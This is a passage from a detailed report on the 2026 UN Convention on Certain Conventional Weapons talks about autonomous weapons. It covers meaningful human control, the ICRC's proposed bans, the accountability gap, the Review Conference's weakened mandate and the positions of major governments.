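The mission fails the GCSP's test for meaningful control from ten past twelve, because the officer no longer knows what is happening around the drone and cannot challenge what it does. A working video link and enough time to veto each strike would probably be sufficient, unless the officer were also watching dozens of other drones. Meaningful control has no agreed threshold, so some of its supporters might accept the mission without a link if the area were truly empty.

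Under "context-appropriate human judgement and control", whether the attack meets the standard depends on how likely civilians were to return. Under Pakistan's distinction, the officer could judge at noon that enemy tanks were lawful targets, but could not weigh the harm to a family that was not there yet. The officer could also start the attack but not stop it. One lawyer could conclude that the context required a live link, and another that the noon reconnaissance was enough. Under the September word order, the second lawyer could add that the drone's timer and boundary were a form of control.

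The three phrases would lead to the same result in easier cases, such as a closed stretch of sea or a crowded city. The wording matters most for places like the farmland, where civilians are absent now but may come back.

### What the ICRC would add

The ICRC accepted the July 2026 version of the elements as a basis for negotiations and asked governments to preserve four parts of it. Three of those parts lost some of their content in September: the prohibitions, the detailed measures on human control, and the requirements for testing and predictability. The group adopted neither of the two additions the ICRC had proposed.

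The more important ban is on developing or using autonomous weapons that attack people. It would cover any weapon that reacts to a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. The ban applies to weapons "designed or used" in this way, so an army could not avoid it by loading a human target profile onto a drone designed to hunt vehicles. A weapon that attacks tanks would remain legal even though it kills their crews.

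One of the ICRC's reasons is that it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law. The weapon may not recognise civilians, or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Killing soldiers who try to surrender can also violate the rule against "no quarter", which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Hankyoreh 21 gives the example of software trained to recognise fighters carrying rifles. If the software has actually learned to look for a person with a long thin object, it may attack someone with an umbrella or a crutch.

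The ICRC is also concerned that police and security forces might use such weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when it is absolutely necessary. It also worries that armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them.

Even where there are no civilians, an automatic gun would have to recognise a soldier surrendering, perhaps at night and through smoke. A commander might still want one in a place that contains only enemy soldiers, such as a trench line far from any village, because it could hold the position at little cost. The ban would allow a gun that a person fires remotely, but jamming might disable it, and an enemy outside the treaty might not accept the same restriction. The ban would therefore have military disadvantages, and the case for it depends on how often machines would misread people. Evidence that they rarely do so in realistic conditions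 would weaken the ICRC's first reason for the ban but not its worry about proliferation.

The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Their status as lawful targets changes much less often than that of a bus used by troops. The ICRC traces the restriction to earlier versions of the rolling text, although the December draft had only the looser phrase "military objects". Under this restriction, armies could not use autonomous weapons against commandeered lorries or buildings, and would have to attack those with weapons that a person aims.

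The two additions reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target, but they would not save the family in the farmhouse, because the drone correctly identified a tank. The limits on time and area, and someone's ability to call off the strike, matter more for bystanders near a correctly identified target.

After the Review Conference, *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 3 December 2026, called on governments to revisit a specific ban on weapons of this kind.

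### Whether existing law is enough

The legal case for a treaty rests on four premises:

1. The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons.
2. They leave too much open about the human role in a lawful attack.
3. New rules along the lines of the draft would add something to them.
4. Without new rules, there may be nobody to hold accountable for an unlawful strike that no one intended.

Opponents of a treaty can fairly say that autonomous weapons are already subject to law. Governments reaffirmed in 2019 that the laws of war apply to these weapons, and even Russia, which opposes new restrictions, repeated this at the preparatory meeting. The December draft also repeats an old clause under which people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers.

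States disagree more about whether the law leaves too much open. A 2024 United Nations document records that some delegations wanted a binding instrument, and a moratorium until it existed, while others held that existing law is sufficient. Russia is in the second group. It sees no convincing argument for preventive bans, believes these weapons can have humanitarian advantages, and wants each state to decide on the forms and methods of human control. On this view, the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already forbid the strikes that people fear, and an army that ignores those rules would also ignore new ones.

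Austria replied that leaving the matter to each state produces a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The September talks support Austria's point. Israel, the United States and Austria all have experienced military lawyers, yet they disagreed about whether the law requires attackers to anticipate a weapon's effects, a basic question for autonomous weapons. An officer planning a two-hour mission therefore has no agreed answer to look up.

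As an alternative to a treaty, the United States proposes that governments compare how they implement the law and continue to work out how its rules apply. This could narrow the differences without binding anyone, but only to the extent that states describe their practice honestly. It also gives no state a reason to adopt the stricter reading.

The third premise is the weakest if one considers only the elements of September 2026. Turkey joined the consensus after declaring that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. It also declared that the word "must" in the text reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only as far as that state has them. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so by its reading a provision that draws on the protocol might bind a neighbour but not Turkey. It added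 that accepting the text does not mean recognising its contents as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

This description of the document is largely correct. The elements are not binding, so they cannot create obligations for Turkey or anyone else. The ICRC, though on the opposite side, took a similar view of their substance and proposed its two additions partly so that the text would not "merely restate" the laws of war. At the preparatory meeting, Panama said that nobody may read the elements as weakening existing prohibitions, especially those on indiscriminate attacks.

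A restatement of existing law can still be useful. The general duty to take feasible precautions does not mention search areas or time limits, and a rule that does is easier to teach, follow and enforce. The December draft would have added more of this detail than the September elements do. Delegations also fought hard over provisions that supposedly changed nothing, perhaps because the provisions would have constrained them. Turkey's statement suggests another explanation, that a government may fear even an accurate summary if courts or other states could later cite it as proof of a rule the government never accepted. Both explanations imply that the exact wording has consequences, and neither shows that the law already contains everything a treaty would add.

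### When nobody intended the strike

The fourth premise concerns what lawyers call the accountability gap, which *Autonomous Armed Drones and the Challenges to Consensus* lists among the open legal questions about these weapons. Suppose the drone over the farmland mistakes a tractor for a tank and kills the driver. The officer believed the drone would attack only tanks, the commander relied on test results, and the programmers never chose this field or this tractor. A soldier who deliberately shot the driver would be a war criminal, but in this case no person decided to shoot the driver.

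Such a case is hard to prosecute because criminal law normally requires a guilty mind. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, although some other war crimes courts have accepted recklessness. If every person in the chain acted carefully, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge.

Sceptics answer that shells already go astray and missiles already malfunction, and that the law treats many of these events as accidents. If everyone took all feasible precautions, the strike on the tractor may have been lawful. Some courts could convict a person who was reckless, for instance by launching a drone that had failed its tests. The state also remains responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation even when no individual is guilty. Under the December draft, states and individuals likewise remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons.

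This answer only partly closes the gap. When a shell goes astray, a person has chosen what to aim at, and investigators can ask what that person knew. With the drone, the software selected the wrong target. Each person involved contributed a small part that looked reasonable by itself, and the more of the choice an army leaves to the machine, the less each of them has to answer for. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) concludes that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. That is plausible for individuals but too strong for states, which can pay compensation even without such control.

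Specific limits would help here because they create specific duties. If binding rules limited how long a mission near villages could last, an officer who exceeded the limit would be at fault even without meaning to harm anyone. A country could punish that breach under its military law, whether or not it was a war crime. Under a general instruction to use the weapon lawfully, fault would again depend on what the officer could have known.

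Part of the gap is also a lack of evidence. To decide whether the officer, the commander or the manufacturer was careless, investigators need to know what the drone's sensors recorded and why its software labelled a tractor a tank. The June draft's traceability requirement would have helped them find out. Moon Ah-young, who heads the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO and observed the talks in Geneva, told Hankyoreh 21 that removing the requirement weakens the basis for working out what went wrong after an accident. An army could still keep such records voluntarily, but it would then control how much evidence exists against its own people.

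## How the talks reached November 2026 without a mandate for a treaty

None of these rules is binding yet, 13 years after governments took up the subject. By November 2026 nearly 100 countries were willing to negotiate a treaty. But the CCW works by consensus, and Russia and the United States objected.

Many international bodies can settle a deadlock by majority vote, at least on procedure. Magnus Løvold explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) that the CCW has no such fallback. Løvold, a critic of the CCW process who works for the Lex International Fund, quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who writes that consensus there "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". This requirement favours any state that prefers no new rules, because it gets its way whenever the talks fail.

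### From informal meetings to a draft

The first mandate, from November 2013, allowed only informal meetings, where participants could exchange views but not draft rules. After three such meetings, the 2016 Review Conference created the expert group, as recorded in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). When the group first met, in November 2017, 22 countries wanted an outright ban. Most of them had small military budgets, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks*.

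In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles that the group had written, none of which limits any weapon. The principles say that the laws of war apply and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. They also call the CCW an appropriate framework for the subject, which suits states that do not want it moved to a forum where they have no veto.

Supporters of a treaty hoped the December 2021 Review Conference would open negotiations. Russia, India and the United States were among those that doubted the need for a treaty, according to sources cited in the Cyprus Mail (2021). The expert group had just finished a round of work with so little agreement that 16 states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, said in a joint statement that they were deeply disappointed (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2021). The conference told the group only to keep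 working on "possible measures".

In November 2023 the parties gave the group the more definite task of writing "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a non-binding document, so supporters of a treaty could treat the work as preparation for one, while opponents could deny that it was. In September 2026 Turkey, for example, joined the consensus on the elements but insisted that they must not become the basis for a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript.

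The need for consensus also affected routine business. The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, and delegations skipped the general debate. According to Reaching Critical Will, the meeting's president, Arthur Kafeero of Uganda, said his nomination depended on the short format. In the expert group, the easiest way to satisfy an objector was often to delete the disputed paragraph. Before the final session, Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" of deletions, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

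Support for negotiations grew in the meantime. In 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. By August 2026, over 70 states had done so, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

### The votes in the General Assembly

The United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has a vote, took up autonomous weapons in 2023. Its disarmament resolutions go first to the First Committee, which includes all the members. In that committee, 164 states voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026. Totals in the full Assembly can differ because attendance does. For example, the 2024 resolution received 166 votes there.

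The first resolution stressed the "urgent need" to address the challenges these weapons pose, as Atlas of Wars reported, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The second led to consultations in New York in May 2025 that were open to states outside the CCW. Robert in den Bosch, the expert group's chair, briefed the newcomers on the work in Geneva (in den Bosch, in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The 2025 resolution was weaker because it only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges". Stop Killer Robots called it extremely disappointing that the text did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiations.

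These totals overstate support for a treaty, because a government can easily support a text that calls for more discussion. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions while opposing new binding rules, and voted against the 2025 resolution. By the campaign's own count midway through the Review Conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, about 65 fewer than had voted in favour a month earlier.

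General Assembly resolutions on weapons do not bind states, and they cannot change how the CCW makes decisions. They can order reports and convene meetings. They can also open treaty negotiations without unanimous support, but none on autonomous weapons has done so.

### The dispute over observers

In August, the UN and the ICRC called the Review Conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The trouble began four days before the conference opened, at two annual CCW meetings on mines, booby traps and explosive remnants of war. The meetings, held on 12 and 13 November, ended without adopting their agendas because Russia refused its consent unless the parties restricted when observers could speak.

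Russia's main target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and often uses its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia wanted all observers to speak in a single slot at the end of the day, "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the whole slot would end. Ireland, which held the EU presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected to these conditions, though it sided with Russia against a treaty.

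On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference itself, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The other parties got around this by meeting informally. Russia also kept observers out, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which retells reports by Politico and NPR. The EU's 27 members could still speak because each is a party, but the ICRC and campaign groups are not parties.

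### The overnight retreat

Delegations considered three timetables. Peru proposed that the expert group negotiate a legally binding protocol within two years, by 2028. About a dozen states and the ICRC wanted to finish in one year. The United States proposed five more years of talks, leading to voluntary guidelines.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority supported the two-year plan early in the week, and describes how the wording then changed.

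| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
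| Saturday, about 2 am | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 am | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Few people seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework treaty with protocols attached. The Friday text would mainly have specified and codified existing law, adding new rules only "where appropriate". Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Russia also reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the CCW's full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

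Løvold wanted a treaty, and his account relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. Other reporting supports its main points. The Reuters report *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) described a Friday draft that put off binding rules and said Russia objected throughout the day. Stanciuc also reports that the final decision used the verb "elaborate".

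The majority gave way because it had more to lose than Russia. The expert group's mandate ran out at the end of 2026, so without a new decision the CCW would have had no body working on autonomous weapons in 2027, an outcome Russia could accept. On Friday, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, pleaded, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands." Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico.

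Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, like Russia and the United States, resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts, similar to one of the compromises from Friday night. The outcome kept the two-year timetable of Peru's plan, rather than the five years the United States wanted, but dropped the commitment to a protocol.

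### What the parties decided

Negotiators announced the deal at 4.30 am on 21 November. The expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on these weapons under international humanitarian law. It will work through 2027 and 2028 and report to the parties in 2028. According to Stanciuc, the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Jurist reports that the group is to recommend whether its text should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and that the parties will decide once drafting is finished.

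The group's last three mandates are easiest to compare side by side. The 2021 wording comes from a United Nations document (2022).

| Decision | What the group had to do | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Open, with existing CCW protocols as an example |
| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | Left open |
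| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Open until the drafting ends |

The verb is therefore the same as in 2021, but the group must now write a complete document instead of just a list of possible contents.

"Elaborate" is vaguer than "negotiate", but it does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. Unlike that committee, the expert group does not know whether it is writing a treaty, which could make drafting difficult. The September talks had already lost one provision over the choice between "shall" and "should".

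Any party, including Russia and the United States, can still block the instrument in the expert group and again when the parties decide on its form. If the parties adopted a protocol, it would take effect six months after 20 states accepted it.

### Progress or failure

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the decision "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, cites both that statement and a report by the broadcaster Swissinfo, which described the outcome as only a minimal consensus. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called it "an empty agreement", and the political theorist Elke Schwarz called it a "damp squib outcome". The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to a clear and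 immediate mandate for negotiations.

Switzerland and the critics disagree partly because they compare the decision with different things. Switzerland points out that consensus made an immediate treaty mandate impossible, so the realistic alternative was no mandate. The critics compare the decision with what nearly 100 states had asked for. Both comparisons are fair, but Switzerland's is useful for judging how well the diplomats did under the CCW's rules, while the critics' is useful for judging whether those rules can produce a treaty.

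The talks have advanced slightly since 2023. The group has a firmer task and a date, but no party gave up its veto or accepted that new law is necessary. Removing "prohibitions and restrictions" also leaves room for an instrument that bans nothing. An early sign of progress would be a 2027 draft that restores some of the provisions lost in September, such as the ban on attacks whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit.

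### Has the CCW made no new law in 30 years?

Critics often say, and the press repeats, that the CCW has made no new weapons law in 30 years. Paul Hannon, a reader, wrote in response to Løvold's article that the CCW had achieved "nothing of substance since 1995".

In 2003 the parties adopted Protocol V, a binding agreement on explosive remnants of war that took effect in 2006, so the claim is false if taken literally. The protocol covers shells, bombs and other munitions that fail to explode or that armies leave behind. Each party must clear them from territory it controls after the fighting ends, and armies must, as far as practicable, record what they fired and share that information to help with clearance. One of the two meetings that Russia stalled on 12 and 13 November was the annual meeting on this protocol.

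It is correct, more narrowly, that the CCW has not forbidden or restricted the use of any weapon since the laser ban of 1995 and the revised mine rules of 1996. Protocol V governs the clean-up and places no limits on which weapons may be used.

The CCW's most recent attempt at a new protocol failed in 2011. The United States, Russia and other large military powers supported limits on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. About 50 states rejected the text because it was weaker than an existing treaty outside the CCW. Supporters of strong rules could use the veto in the same way in 2028 if the only instrument proposed would make current practice look acceptable.

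### Negotiating through the General Assembly

States that want a treaty could ask the General Assembly to open negotiations, which would take a majority or, at most, two thirds of the votes. The Assembly has done this before over the objections of major powers. The resolution on the cybercrime treaty passed by 79 votes to 60, with the United States against. In 2017 a conference the Assembly had convened adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, although the nuclear-armed states stayed away.

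The most relevant precedent is the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference that required consensus. Within a week, its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. If the expert group produces a draft worth adopting, supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could do the same with it, so two more years in the CCW would not be wasted even if Russia blocked the result.

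Negotiating through the UN General Assembly would include the roughly 65 UN members that have not joined the CCW, and the treaty could also cover police and border forces. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes the Assembly as more flexible than the CCW. But the states with the most advanced weapons could vote against the treaty and then refuse to join it. The Assembly might also tell negotiators to work by consensus, as it did at first with the Arms Trade Treaty, which would again let any state block the treaty.

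### A treaty among willing states

The other option is for a group of governments to negotiate outside the CCW. In October 1996, a few months after the CCW had adopted weak rules on landmines, Canada invited other states to agree on a complete ban, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997. Norway started similar talks on cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to open negotiations, and 107 states adopted a treaty in May 2008. Both negotiations took less than two years.

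They were fast because the participants had already accepted the aim. Opponents could stay away or attend as observers, but could not block the text. The drawback was that the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Members can also leave, and five countries that border Russia have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban. The record of these two treaties is the best evidence of how much a ban achieves without the main military powers.

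Autonomous weapons are also harder to regulate by treaty than either of those. A landmine ban covers a fairly well-defined object with many known victims. A two-tier treaty would need to separate the autonomous weapons it bans from those it restricts, and some states that support it already own missile defences that count as autonomous.

Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, nevertheless urged Norway and other countries before the conference to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on these treaties. Similar calls followed the failure of 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that some people saw that failure as the best opportunity in years for effective action, and Amnesty International UK reported that Austria's foreign minister and New Zealand's disarmament minister had both called for a new law. Five years later, most of the same governments were back in the CCW asking for a mandate.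 Many of them evidently valued the military powers' participation, or did not want to pay for and lead a separate negotiation.

Preparing to negotiate elsewhere might still help the talks inside the CCW. On the last night in Geneva, the majority accepted almost any wording because it had no other forum for the subject. If a government had already offered to host negotiations outside the CCW, a Russian refusal in 2028 would no longer end the effort, and the United States and Russia would have to decide whether to help write a treaty or leave it to others.

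## What the main governments want and why

Some governments want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons soon. Others would negotiate first and decide later whether the result will be binding, and still others would accept only voluntary guidance and their own national rules. UN votes are a poor guide to these differences. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 states backed a resolution in October asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Nine states abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. An instrument can be a voluntary code, so governments that reject binding rules could still vote yes.

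The governments' own statements are more informative. Many governments stated their views at the preparatory meeting in September 2026, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* provides a machine-generated transcript of that meeting.

### Governments that want a treaty soon

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal. They want to hold 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and have a draft protocol ready for the CCW's annual meeting later that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

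Their main reasons are urgency and legal clarity. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the technology is advancing too fast for governments to wait. New Zealand said a treaty would create common obligations and a lasting framework. Mexico argued that the earlier talks had already identified what needs regulating, so another round on the same issues would add little. Some of these countries also hope to restore provisions that the expert group dropped or weakened in September. For example, Mexico wanted stronger text on traceability and bias, and Brazil regretted losing the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit.

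Pakistan has argued against using existing law as the standard for new rules. In March, some delegations objected to "human control" because the phrase does not appear in the laws of war. Pakistan answered that governments should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, not whether the words are already in the law (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Pakistan may also have a strategic interest, since India, its larger and richer rival, prefers further talks and might give up more under limits that both countries accepted.

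Peru's position is less clear. Its ambassador, Elmer Schialer, drafted the plan for a protocol by 2028, with 15 days of negotiations in each of two years, but he did so as chair of a conference committee. In its own, more cautious statement in September, Peru asked for a mandate bold enough to allow real progress and balanced enough to win broad support.

Most of these countries would give up little, since they are not among the leading makers of autonomous weapons. But they could be targets of such weapons, so their interest is as direct as that of the leading makers. The Philippines made a related point in September, when it objected to treating the subject as mainly a matter for the great military powers.

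These governments were also less firm in November than in September. Brazil had said that merely continuing the old mandate was not acceptable, and Ireland had said that the time for conceptual discussion had passed. Both then accepted a mandate to draft an instrument without a commitment to negotiate a treaty. South Africa wanted negotiations but warned against moving them outside the CCW, saying that competing forums would deepen the divisions. That position helps explain why these governments had so little leverage, since a government that rules out other forums has no obvious next step when Russia refuses.

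### Governments that leave the legal form open

Press accounts of the November conference differ on whether several governments resisted binding rules. According to Stanciuc, Politico separated France and Germany from the states that resisted. The Guardian grouped them with those states, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

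| Government | Its own statement in September | Politico's account | The Guardian's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Open to negotiating an instrument | Wanted binding and non-binding parts | Wanted a non-binding agreement |
| Germany | Deeper work on a "meaningful instrument" | Wanted an "international instrument", not a binding protocol | Wanted a non-binding agreement |
| Britain | A new mandate with "broad support" | Resisted binding rules | Wanted a non-binding agreement |
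| South Korea | More discussion, with all major states | Resisted binding rules | Wanted a non-binding agreement |
| Japan | More discussion, towards rules that "command consensus" | Resisted binding rules | Wanted a non-binding agreement |
| China | More development of rules within the CCW | – | Supported a new protocol or was willing to consider one |

France's statement fits Politico's version better. France said in September that the new mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that it would work with any mandate all parties could accept. Germany did not ask for negotiations. It stressed that the talks could have failed in many ways and that such agreements have become rare in Geneva, which suggests that it puts a high priority on keeping every party involved.

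Singapore gave the clearest argument for this caution. It told the same meeting that many would see a binding treaty as the gold standard, but that a premature one would be ineffective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out. This is a serious objection, because a treaty most needs to change the conduct of those states. But if every treaty has to wait for them, they control when it happens, and Singapore did not say how long others should wait.

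Britain is closer to opposing a treaty than its careful wording suggests. In its September statement, it praised the CCW for combining the laws of war with military and technical expertise, and asked for a way forward that could keep the existing consensus. It did not mention negotiations or a binding instrument. Russia and the United States oppose a treaty, so a mandate that keeps the consensus cannot promise one. The statement is therefore consistent with both press accounts.

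British public opinion does not seem to be the obstacle. In an October 2026 survey that Løvold cites, 94 percent of British respondents favoured a treaty to control AI weapons. However, the Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, campaigns for such a treaty, and support for "control" does not show which limits people would accept if an enemy rejected them.

South Korea and Japan gave similar reasons. South Korea wanted all major states in the process so that any rules would be practical and effective, and it warned against dividing the work among several forums. This is understandable, since North Korea voted against the October resolution and might reject limits that the South accepted. Japan called for "universal and effective norms" that consider both humanitarian and security concerns. Neither government ruled out a treaty, but both wanted the major powers included, which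 for now has much the same effect as opposing one.

### China and Ukraine

In a short statement in September, China supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the CCW and expected the Review Conference to reach a mutually acceptable mandate through "consensus-based negotiations". In the transcript, these negotiations are about the mandate, not a treaty, and China did not mention a protocol.

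The Guardian reported that China supported a protocol, or was at least willing to consider one, which goes further than China's own September statement. Both can be accurate, since China may have changed its position by November or said more during the talks. Either position would commit China to little if it still wanted a protocol to cover only the weapons in its narrow 2018 definition.

China has presented its policy as a check on stronger powers. At the 2021 Review Conference, its ambassador Li Song urged great powers to show restraint and opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post. Meanwhile, China's own army is trying to automate much of warfare. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022. The researchers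 found that the army was developing prototypes to pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. The requests show what the army wants rather than what works, and they don't break any rule that China has accepted. But they make it unlikely that China would agree to a broad ban.

The evidence on Ukraine's position in November is weaker. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian includes Ukraine among "European and NATO states" that supported a protocol or were willing to consider one. That category is too broad to establish any single government's view, because Britain, France and Germany resisted binding law, according to the same summary. The October vote shows only that Ukraine did not oppose negotiations on an instrument.

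Ukraine might support a protocol that used the September description, because it would not restrict most of Ukraine's current drones, whose pilots usually choose the targets. Ukraine could also take part in the negotiations and then decline to join the protocol. Its choice would be harder if Russian jamming forced it to use drones that find their own targets.

### Governments that prefer guidance or national rules

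Russia, Israel, Turkey and India all resist a treaty, or at least want to put one off, but for different reasons.

Russia considers existing law sufficient. At the preparatory meeting it asked that the expert group "remain a forum for discussions" and said that taking up the subject anywhere else would be counterproductive. It also promised to work constructively towards a mandate everyone could accept. Two months later it blocked the conference's agenda. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for a statement all parties could accept.

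Russia's statements about human control also conflict. In September it called human control an important part of complying with the law. But Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat telling a UN debate in May 2023 that human control was the priority for many delegations, and that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different".

Israel said little about its reasons in September. It stressed that the expert group's report leaves open the legal form of any future rules, and offered to continue the discussion in the CCW. Its objections to individual provisions reveal more. It opposed the requirement that attackers anticipate a weapon's effects, and a strict version of that rule could restrict Israel's Harpy, a weapon that hunts radars.

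Turkey's reasons are partly commercial. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey rejected a binding instrument at the expert group's last session and added that the group's report should not restrict legitimate research and industrial activity, or require anyone to share source code or training data. Both points protect Turkish makers of loitering munitions. The concern about source code is reasonable, but a treaty could address it by letting each state keep its own records and inspect its own software.

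India asked for a mandate that allows enough time for further deliberation, during which states could compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. It does not want rules to impede research or stigmatise new technologies, and it pointed out that countries "inhabit different security realities". It also opposes parallel sets of rules in other forums. These positions leave more room for compromise than Russia's view that existing law is sufficient, which gives states nothing to negotiate. A treaty that protected research and allowed a long transition would answer two of India's concerns.

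### The United States

The United States wants to explain existing law in more detail without adding to it. It favors voluntary exchanges between states on how they apply the law, and in September it also asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. This work would be useful, but a long timetable also suits a government that wants no new rules, so the proposal alone does not show whether the United States cares more about doing the work or avoiding new rules.

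Varella reports that in March the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith describes an officer's state of mind, so an officer could meet that standard and still have no way to stop the weapon.

American policy at home is more specific. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. Both versions use the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive allows weapons that attack without human approval if they pass a special review, though news reports sometimes describe it as a ban on such weapons.

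Under the 2023 version, a new autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The first approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement and that the weapon can keep to the area and time its commander intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. The officials also look at the testing plans and a preliminary legal review.

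Before the military fields a weapon, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes over from the research official. By then, developers must have shown in realistic tests that the weapon works as intended and resists tampering. Operators must have training and controls they can understand, and lawyers must have completed a full legal review.

The main exemption from the senior review covers guided weapons whose operator has selected the target. Another covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. The 2023 version extended this exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. It also added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and set up a working group to advise the reviewers. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not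 the legal review.

The Pentagon's directive is stricter in some respects than the elements the expert group adopted in September, which weakened the provisions on testing. The United States is resisting international commitments to some standards it already applies at home. One possible reason is that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its directive without asking another government, or even Congress.

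Recent decisions favour speed. Hiebert describes a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to remove "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. According to the memo, AI agents will assist with everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. An official could regard a two-stage weapons review as one of those barriers, although Hiebert does not mention the directive. Stanciuc reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. This suggests that the Pentagon expects autonomous weapons to become a lasting part of its forces, but it does not show how many have passed the review.

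Words and practice differ most clearly on voluntary rules, which the United States says it prefers. In February 2026, a summit in Spain on responsible military AI produced a non-binding declaration on human oversight, risk assessment and testing. Hiebert reports that only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed it. China refused to sign, and so did the United States, which had endorsed the previous summit's document.

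Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports one commentator's view that both countries found the declaration too general and lacking in practical force. That would be an odd reason for the United States, which has opposed making such rules binding in Geneva. The commentator's more convincing explanation is that military AI is secret and hard to check, so each side worries that the other would sign and then cheat.

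### The argument from rivalry

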